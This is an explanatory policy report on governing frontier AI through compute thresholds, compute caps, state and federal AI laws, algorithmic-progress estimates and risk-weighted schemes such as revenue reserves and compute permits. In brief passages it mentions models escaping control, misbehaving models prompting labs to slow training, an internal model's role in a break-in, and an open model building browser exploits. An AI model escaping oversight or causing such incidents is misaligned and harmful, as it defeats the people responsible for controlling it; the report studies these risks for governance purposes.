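| Also above $500 million in yearly revenue | All of these, plus: publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; publish summaries of risk assessments; regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |

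A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Each developer writes its own risk plan, choosing how to decide whether a model is too dangerous and what to do if it is. The law then requires the developer to follow that plan, so a developer can limit its obligations by promising less. Banks that used their own risk models had similar freedom, but regulators set the formula that converted their estimates into required capital. California has no such formula, but it requires large developers to publish their plans, which lets outsiders compare them.

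According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers made the bill less strict to win over opponents. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute line. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. Instead, a state department will recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide. Unlike the European Commission, California therefore cannot designate a capable model that falls below the line. According to the law's findings, models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, and the state may then need another law.

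The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute and revenue tests as SB 53 and nearly the same duties, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also includes what looks like a licensing requirement, since a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

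The statement, however, covers the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. That part of the law doesn't let the regulator reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any costs it owes.

For other violations, New York can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Before the state amended the act, these limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation. Under the European rules, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A large developer could treat the American penalties as a minor expense, though it might still worry about its reputation.

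### Bills before Congress

Three federal proposals would go further than the state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers wait for government approval before releasing an advanced model, even if the government had found nothing wrong. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

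The last of these powers is the most direct restraint in any of the three. It would apply to what models can do, whereas a compute cap applies to one input to making them. The government would also have to measure capability well enough to tell how fast it is growing. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and Congress has passed none of the three.

### Proposals for a cap

Some campaigners and researchers want a limit on compute itself. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes banning anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second. He includes the second limit because a developer can also get more out of a model by running it faster or in many copies. Aguirre would enforce the limits partly through the chips, which would need regular cryptographic permission to keep working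 in large clusters.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting work on superintelligence, would set the limit a thousand times lower. Its 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require governments to monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would also have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not easily break the limit with a cluster small enough to escape registration.

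*A Narrow Path* (2024), from the British campaign group ControlAI, proposes tiered limits. Developers would need licenses for larger training runs, and only an international laboratory could train models above the top limit. A treaty would set the limits for everyone, and national regulators would license developers and data centers.

These caps would have very different effects. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 4% of the compute allowed under Aguirre's limit and 38 times the amount allowed under the draft treaty. A cap of 10²⁷ operations would not affect a company with no plans to exceed 10²⁶.

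All three proposals depend on governments knowing where the chips are and how they are being used. A threshold needs less enforcement because developers have little to gain by hiding a training run if crossing the threshold only means more paperwork. Under a cap, the developer with the most to gain from a larger model also has the strongest reason to conceal it or to move to a country outside the treaty.

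### How many models cross the lines

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ operations and two were above 10²⁶, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how these numbers will grow:

| By the end of 2028 | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵ operations | 165 | 103–306 |
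| Models above 10²⁶ operations | 81 | 45–148 |

They start with the world's AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower one given three times the weight. They assume that 40% of this compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% into training models for release in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

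In that pattern, developers used about ten times as much compute in total on models that each took ten times as much to train. Each tenfold range of training compute therefore contains about the same number of models. Suppose developers release 15 models a year in each range. Then 15 of the year's new models are above 10²⁵ operations when the largest training run uses 10²⁶, and 30 are when the largest uses 10²⁷. If the largest run grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, that tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

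A fixed threshold therefore covers more new models each year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number, and Kumar and Manning put the median at 14 to 16 models a year. But a company would find it harder to predict whether its model would be covered, since that would depend on what its competitors had trained.

The forecast covers a different set of models from the AI Act. It includes models available only outside Europe and some image and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose. It also relies on a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones. A year after the forecast, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the European threshold in the coming months. That is consistent with the predicted growth but too vague to test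 the forecast's numbers.

The number of models above the threshold matters because someone has to examine them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That would have been about one person per model in April 2025, but only one for every four or five if there were 165 models.

### The case for a cheap filter

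Heim and Koessler treat a compute threshold as a filter, and so does the Institute for Law and AI's article. Defenders of thresholds do not claim that thresholds limit training.

Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins. If a company plans a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the regulator can ask about security and testing before the model exists. Capability tests require a model, and user counts are available only after its release. Compute is also easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out chips can check the figure without seeing the model. Since large runs are expensive, a compute threshold leaves out most small companies and universities.

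A threshold can catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Catching a harmless model places little burden on its developer if it triggers only a notification and some tests. Missing a dangerous one could be much worse, which is a reason to set the threshold low and to let regulators designate models below it, as the Commission can. How often either error happens depends on how closely compute tracks capability.

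Heim and Koessler would also let a threshold trigger some safeguards as a precaution, provided that the developer could drop them if testing showed they were unnecessary. This would make the threshold constrain developers more. A developer that had to secure its model against sophisticated thieves before testing it might delay a large training run until it had paid for the security, even though no rule forbade the run.

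### Rules triggered by the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers based on features of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, instead of the compute used to train a model. They think much of the risk comes from how a developer runs its whole operation, including its security and its internal use of models, and that one model's training run is a poor guide to that.

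California and New York already use a company test, but they apply it only to developers that have crossed the compute line. New York had first defined its large developers by compute as well, and replaced this with California's revenue test when it amended the law. The choice of test matters most for unusual companies. The next table applies three tests to four invented ones, with an invented spending line of $1 billion a year:

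| Company | Above the EU line? | Full duties under SB 53? | Spends over $1 billion on AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: run of 2 × 10²⁶, revenue of $10 billion, research spending of $8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New laboratory: run of 2 × 10²⁶, no revenue, research spending of $3 billion | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficient laboratory: run of 5 × 10²⁴, revenue of $2 billion, research spending of $1.5 billion | No, unless designated | No | Yes |
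| Online retailer: small models only, revenue of $200 billion, research spending of $2 billion | No | No | Yes |

A revenue test misses a new laboratory funded by investors, even if it is training a model as powerful as anyone's. A spending test covers both that laboratory and an efficient one, but also a retailer that uses AI to recommend products. Regulators could exempt the retailer by adding a test of what the company builds, but this would make the rule more complicated.

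A company-based trigger also stops developers from avoiding duties by keeping each training run just below the compute threshold. But a company could still move spending to a partner or relabel it, as American banks did with their checking deposits. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the revenue of affiliated companies together. A spending test, like a compute threshold, determines which companies have duties, but whether it restrains them depends on what those duties require.

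### Slack limits and triggers

The comparison with reserve requirements is partly right. Neither a reserve requirement at a large Western central bank nor any compute threshold in law stops the regulated quantity from growing. The reasons are different:

| Rule | As the quantity grows | What could stop the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve requirement | The bank needs more reserves | A central bank that refuses to supply reserves, or makes them too expensive |
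| Capital ratio | The bank needs more capital | The bank's inability or unwillingness to raise it |
| Compute threshold | Duties begin once and then stay the same | Only the cost of the duties |
| Compute cap | Nothing changes until the cap | The cap itself |

A reserve requirement is a limit that the central bank keeps from constraining banks, but could make constraining without changing the ratio. A compute threshold doesn't limit training at all. If the EU lowered its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations, more developers would have duties, but they could all still train models of any size. Lowering a cap on training compute by the same amount would make many planned runs illegal.

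A threshold can still influence a developer's choice close to the threshold. Suppose a developer expects to earn $200 million from a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations and $300 million from one trained with four times as much. It will train the larger model unless the duties cost more than $100 million. If thresholds deterred many developers, we would expect an unusually large number of models just below 10²⁵.

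Compute thresholds were not designed to limit training, so they would not limit it even if compute were the right quantity to target. Critics say reserve requirements fail because they target the wrong quantity, but it is misleading to say the same of compute thresholds. The criticism properly applies to a cap, which would limit compute but could still fail to limit what models can do.

Governments can also restrain a developer without compute rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare article, describes this and a government request that led OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. The administration's only official framework for seeing models before release was voluntary.

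Anthropic's models became available again on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, because the government had lifted the restriction. The restriction had therefore been binding in the sense used for banks. It limited access to finished models, however, and a developer under such a restriction can keep training the next one.

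## Measurements of whether training compute limits what AI can do

A cap on training compute would limit what AI can do only to the extent that developers need more compute to build more capable models. Developers clearly did need it when the European Union drafted its AI Act. In a 2025 article, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind estimated that 90–99% of all training compute in that period went to pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. With more compute, developers could train larger models on more text, and those models reliably did better. A regulator who knew how much compute the main run used could therefore make a fair guess at what the model could do.

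### How the link weakened

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by trial and error to work through problems at length before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, o1 at its highest setting scored 77%. GPT-4o, the model OpenAI probably built it from, scored 48%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

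Some of that gain came from o1 spending more computation on each answer than GPT-4o does. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute went into either model. The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a clearer comparison by reporting R1-Zero's scores as training went on. Over 8,000 steps of trial-and-error training, the model's score on a contest for American high-school students rose from 10% to 71%. This training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training had.

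Other methods use compute that a regulator's count may leave out. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the teacher's own training. Developers also train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The AI Act counts such compute, whereas President Biden's order did not. Neither counts compute for the reward models that grade a model's attempts during trial-and-error training. Finally, a developer can make a finished model more capable without further training by giving it a web browser or a place to run code.

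Distillation is a bigger loophole in a compute threshold than in a compute cap. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model that falls below it. They estimate that reusing a model in this way reduces the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and suggest applying the threshold's duties to the student whenever its teacher was above the threshold. A cap would make the teacher illegal, unless the developer had trained it before the cap took effect.

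These examples are now old, and reasoning training has become standard. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

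Reasoning training is unlikely to keep using as little compute as it did for o1. In 2025 the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, it would go from a tenth of pre-training compute to about the same amount in roughly half a year. After that it could grow only as fast as developers' total compute. The first large gains took little compute partly because developers had hardly used the method before.

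The leading developers do not publish their training compute, so it is hard to measure how closely capability follows compute in current models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that researchers have no estimate for half the models in the best public dataset. These include almost all the leading models of the past year. The developers know the figures, and some have to report them to regulators.

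### Using more compute per answer

A developer can also make up for less training by using more compute to produce each answer. The simplest way is to have the model attempt a problem many times and pick the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos collected results from earlier experiments of this kind. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many attempts helped as much as five times the training compute. On a coding benchmark, a thousand times as many attempts helped more than a hundred times the training compute.

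From such results, they estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. Using even more compute per answer usually doesn't improve performance further. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, probably because a computer can check the answers. In those fields, using 100,000 to a million times the normal compute per answer reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

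Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the numbers are rough because the experiments weren't designed to measure this trade-off. The numbers also come mostly from models that predate reasoning training. A model trained to think at length may make better use of extra compute than one that just tries again.

The trade-off is worthwhile only for some users. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which normally needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. One trained with 10²⁶ is about ten times as large and needs about 10¹². If the smaller model uses 1,000 times its normal compute, the two should perform about equally well. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the total compute is:

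| | Smaller model, 1,000 times normal use | Larger model, normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Each answer | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
| Total after 1 million answers | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Total after 1 billion answers | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | 1.01 × 10²⁶ |
| Total after 100 billion answers | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

A company with a popular chatbot would soon give a billion answers, and by then it would have been better off training the larger model. Someone looking for a single flaw in a piece of software might never need a million answers. A cap on training therefore restrains companies that sell to the mass market much more than it restrains a user with a few valuable questions, who may be more dangerous. Aguirre's proposed limit on how fast a model may run is meant to cover this gap.

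The capacity to run AI models is also growing faster than a count of operations suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on chip speed.

### A fixed cap after three years

Better methods and better data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If they reduce it threefold every year, a training run at a fixed cap keeps getting more productive:

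Equivalent compute today = cap × (yearly gain)^years = 10²⁵ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁶

Three years later, a developer that obeyed a cap of 10²⁵ operations could therefore build what takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations today.

Until recently, the usual estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical review from February 2026, lists three such estimates. Epoch AI found that the required compute halved every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed fourfold in 2025, and a study of AI prices estimated threefold.

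Newer estimates are much further apart. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then averages the trends using subjective weights. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.

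| Yearly gain | Estimate | What a run of 10²⁵ is worth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, data and size fixed | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | Ho, low end | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | Earlier usual estimate | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 | Ho, best guess | 10²⁸ |
| 50 | Ho, high end | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 60 | MIRI | 2.2 × 10³⁰ |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's estimate excludes improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI's estimate measures how fast developers catch up with a level already reached by another developer, which is easier when they can learn from the leader's model. If every developer obeyed the same cap, none would be far enough ahead for the others to learn from, so the highest figures probably overstate what a capped developer could do.

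Many estimates also depend on a handful of models with uncertain training compute, and on benchmarks that developers may have trained for. One of Ho's papers assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Ho accepts that without this assumption, the estimated growth rate could fall to as little as a ninth.

Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones. Ho describes an experiment that compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called an LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the measured progress may therefore have come from making training runs larger, which a cap would stop. But the experiment used tiny runs by current standards, and the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach 10²³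 operations.

Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the most likely explanation. His observation is the closest thing to a test of a cap, but no cap was in force, so it is weak evidence about how developers would behave under one. It does suggest that progress can continue for a year at roughly constant compute.

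To stop capability from rising, a regulator would have to lower the cap as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, which 37 A100 chips could reach in about a year at their rated speed. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to 10²², which a single A100 could reach in about a year. No inspector could monitor every chip in the world, so a cap can delay increases in capability but probably cannot prevent them permanently.

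How long a cap on training compute delays a developer depends on how fast its compute would have grown without the cap. Suppose that training runs would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, and that the developer is already at the cap. If methods improve tenfold a year, three years of progress under the cap equal 1.8 years without it. If methods improve threefold a year, three years under the cap equal only 1.3 years without it. The cap is a binding constraint on capability in both cases because loosening it would speed up progress, even though capability keeps growing under the cap.

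Some people in the industry would prefer a measure that reflects better methods as well as compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies share their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who thinks this is much better than compute alone because efficiency gains account for so much of the recent acceleration. Perplexity still doesn't capture the effects of reasoning training and tools.

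### Why falling prices are a different measurement

By most estimates, the cost of using AI at a given level of performance has fallen even faster than the training compute needed to reach that level. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months. The decline is fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year. Two years later, it has slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

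The price of an answer can fall while training compute rises, so it would be a mistake to put the 13 into the formula for the cap. Suppose a developer trained two models that get the same test scores, one with 400 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 100 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the shortcut given earlier, the smaller model took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about twice as many as the larger one. But it costs a quarter as much to run, so a developer with many customers will prefer it. Prices also depend on chip costs, competition, and how much money a company is willing to lose to attract users.

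*The Price of Progress* (2025), the source of the price-based estimate among the three in the February review, tries to separate these causes. It finds that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After limiting the comparison to open models, where companies have less room to charge a premium, and removing the fall in hardware prices, it attributes about threefold a year to better methods. That figure is for running models, so it does not confirm the similar figures for training.

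Estimates of how fast prices fall also depend on the method. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year, and the price of a given level of quality fell by about 52% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Roodman and Bye's figure is much larger partly because they follow the cheapest model at each score, which many buyers don't use.

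Cheaper answers matter for policy because they let more people afford a capability once a model has it. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Rules on training have no effect on these models once people have downloaded them.

### What developers are short of

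Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. But supply is growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A single developer can grow faster than this by outbidding the others. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026. That spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. A bank short of reserves can also outbid other banks. But a central bank can supply new reserves the same day, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

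Chips need electricity and buildings to run, so it is hard to say which of the three is scarcest. Ritchie treats them together as the slow part of AI progress and contrasts them with know-how, which can spread much faster. DeepSeek, for example, seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute.

Developers also pay heavily for data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, and Ho writes that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. If developers can buy useful data this easily, data is more of a cost than a fixed limit. The same could be true of research staff, although nobody has measured how much faster a laboratory would advance with twice as many good researchers and the same chips.

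AI systems that do research would change the answer, because a company could then add researchers by running more copies, and a shortage of staff would become a shortage of chips. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how far this could go. If the benefits of new methods show up only in large training runs, more researchers will not help much without more compute for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, points to a different limit. Even millions of virtual researchers would have to divide up the work and combine the results.

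*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their trial-and-error training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. During the slowdown, more chips would not have sped up that part of their work, because the developers were not confident that the next model would be safe.

Of the possible limits on developers' total compute, chips have the strongest evidence. The evidence that chips limit capability is more indirect, because a developer might use additional chips to serve more customers with the same models.

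### One training run and the whole supply

A developer divides its chips among training models, running experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. The final training runs of released models accounted for a minority of that $5 billion, and most of the rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

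A cap on the size of a training run restricts almost none of this. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At a third of their rated speed, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough for 2,000 training runs at a cap of 10²⁵ or 20 at Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷. A developer under a cap could use its chips to test new methods on smaller models, generate better data, or run the models it already has for longer on each problem.

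OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, even though its resources had grown, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A cap set just above GPT-4.5's training compute would therefore not have affected GPT-5. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably reverse this decline in training compute.

Restricting a developer's whole supply of chips would affect every use, but the developer would choose what to cut. With 20% fewer chips, it might keep its largest training run and offer customers less. European banks made a similar choice in 2011, when they reduced syndicated lending.

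A regulator would therefore need to know how developers divide their compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) includes a snapshot of how the company divides its own. Anthropic proposes that outside evaluators monitor this allocation, and expects it to change if companies agree to slow down together.

### Why a filter can still work

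A cap fails if a developer builds a dangerous model with less compute than the cap allows, but a threshold used as a filter only has to ensure that regulators test the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on these grounds and proposes restricting only the models that fail the tests.

Better methods do not necessarily stop training compute from limiting what AI can do. A developer with ten times as much compute as its rivals can use the same methods and still get a better model, and methods that work best in large runs increase its advantage. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes more compute, for both training and use, as the key to AI progress. Even the 2025 article on the weaknesses of compute as a measure predicts that new capabilities will keep appearing where developers use the most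 compute.

GPT-5 fits this argument poorly because the previous model used more training compute. A compute threshold can still work as a filter despite such exceptions if regulators set it well below the largest training runs. They would need developers' own figures to apply it, because outside estimates can be too imprecise. An estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction covers everything from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶, too wide a range to show whether a model is above the European threshold.

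A compute threshold works less well as a filter for dangers that don't require the most capable model. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It built them by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. If the compute needed to train such a model falls tenfold a year, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations next year will match one trained with just over 10²⁵ today, and a threshold that stays at 10²⁵ will miss them.

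## Proposals for risk-weighted obligations on AI developers

Three proposals from 2026 would make developers hold more of something as their models become riskier, which none of the compute rules described so far does. The first would require developers to set aside part of their revenue, the second to buy permits for training compute, and the third to test and restrict the models they use internally. All three use risk weights, and their proposers all cite bank capital rules as a precedent.

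### A reserve on revenue

A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI, which tries to make models' reasoning possible to check, has proposed a reserve based on token revenue. (Companies usually charge for language models by the token.) The more capable a model is and the harder it is to verify, the larger the share of its revenue the developer would set aside. For a developer that earns $10 billion a year from one kind of model, the suggested rates work out as follows:

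| Kind of model | Share of revenue | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized, with mathematical proofs covering more than 80% of its outputs | 1–3% | $100–300 million |
| General, with standard evaluations and outside red-teaming passed | 5–10% | $0.5–1 billion |
| Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $2–3.5 billion or more |

Independent alignment researchers would produce and check the measurements that determine a model's tier. A developer that moved its model from the top tier to the middle one would free between $1 billion and $3 billion. The proposer expects investors to enforce the rule by paying less for shares in a company whose reserve holds down its earnings. A lower share price would give the company a reason to avoid the top tier, but it would not penalize the company for failing to set the money aside.

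The reserve costs the developer much less than its full amount, because the developer still owns the money. If the developer earns 4% on safe bonds while its investors expect 12%, keeping $2–3.5 billion in bonds costs 8% of that sum, or $160–280 million a year. This is 1.6–2.8% of revenue, which a fast-growing company could probably absorb or pass on to customers.

A reserve set at a fixed percentage of a model's revenue grows only as fast as that revenue. If revenue doubles to $20 billion, the reserve for an unverifiable model doubles to $4–7 billion. The proposer also expects this reserve to grow faster than revenue, but that would happen only if the regulator kept raising the percentage.

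A bigger problem is that a model used only inside the company earns no revenue, so a developer that must set aside 35% of a model's revenue sets aside nothing for it. If the developer sells a middle-tier model and also runs a far more dangerous one internally, it sets aside $0.5–1 billion, the same as if the internal model did not exist. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, the model with the broadest confirmed role was an internal model of this kind. Internal work is also a large part of what developers do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, in one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

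Another problem is that the reserve would depend on prices. A developer that halved its prices would halve its reserve if usage stayed the same. A developer that gave away a model's weights would set aside nothing for that model, even though it could no longer control who used it.

### Permits for weighted compute

A carbon market caps total emissions and lets companies trade the right to emit. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes the same for training compute. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and signs of capability, and cap the total compute available for those runs in each period. Developers would need permits for the compute they used, and could buy and sell them. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier:

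Permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no values for the multiplier. If it were 0.5 for a developer with strong safeguards and 2 for one with weak safeguards, then for a run of 10²⁶ operations the first would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the second for 2 × 10²⁶. At a hypothetical price of $1 million per 10²⁴ operations, the first developer would pay $50 million and the second $200 million, a difference of $150 million.

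The cap applies to weighted compute, so it does not fix the total amount of training. If the regulator issued permits for 10²⁷ weighted operations, the industry could do five runs of 10²⁶ operations with a multiplier of 2, or twenty with a multiplier of 0.5. Total training could quadruple under the same cap if developers became safer or evaluators became more lenient.

Governments issued too many permits in the early years of the European carbon market, and the price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. A compute cap would also need tightening because better methods let developers get more from the same compute every year.

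The multiplier is also hard to set in time, because a developer needs permits before it trains a model and evaluators can't test the model until it exists. Evaluators could inspect the developer's security and earlier models in advance. The regulator could also demand more permits afterwards if the new model turned out riskier than expected, but the developer would already have the model by then.

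Christoph would auction permits and spend some of the money on audits and evaluation in countries that lack them. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, point out that many leading carbon markets give permits away to discourage companies from moving to places with looser rules. AI developers might move for the same reason. Bornstein and Bedi's own cap-and-trade scheme has no risk weights because it is meant to make AI more efficient. It would reward an efficient but dangerous model over a safe but less efficient one.

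### Compute, autonomy and reach

The models that a revenue reserve misses are the whole subject of Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. The proposal covers models that developers use for their own research, testing and production, and adjusts each model's training compute for what the model can do and whom it can affect:

Weighted compute = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy depends on factors such as the model's tools, memory and network access. Reach is the share of systems and users that the model could affect if it went wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry so far.

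Mehta considers a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. About 400 of the developer's researchers use it, and it can write to a system that feeds the company's production software.

- Best estimate: (3 × 10²⁶) × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵
- Cautious estimate: (3 × 10²⁶) × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

The cautious estimate takes the upper end of the plausible range for each factor, and it is the one that counts. The range for autonomy is wide because the developer disclosed only part of what the agent can use. Mehta starts the strictest tier at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent is in that tier because of what its developer kept back. (This cutoff and the ones below are illustrations, which a pilot would adjust.)

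Because the formula multiplies its factors, a model with no reach scores zero however capable it is. Mehta would therefore set a small minimum for reach for models above some level of capability, and rescore a model whenever its reach changes. The minimum might have little effect. If it were 0.05, the agent in a sealed environment would score about 1.3 × 10²⁵ on the cautious estimate, a quarter of the strictest tier's threshold.

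Next comes testing. Each hour that an expert spends trying to make the model misbehave counts for more if the expert is independent and has full access:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
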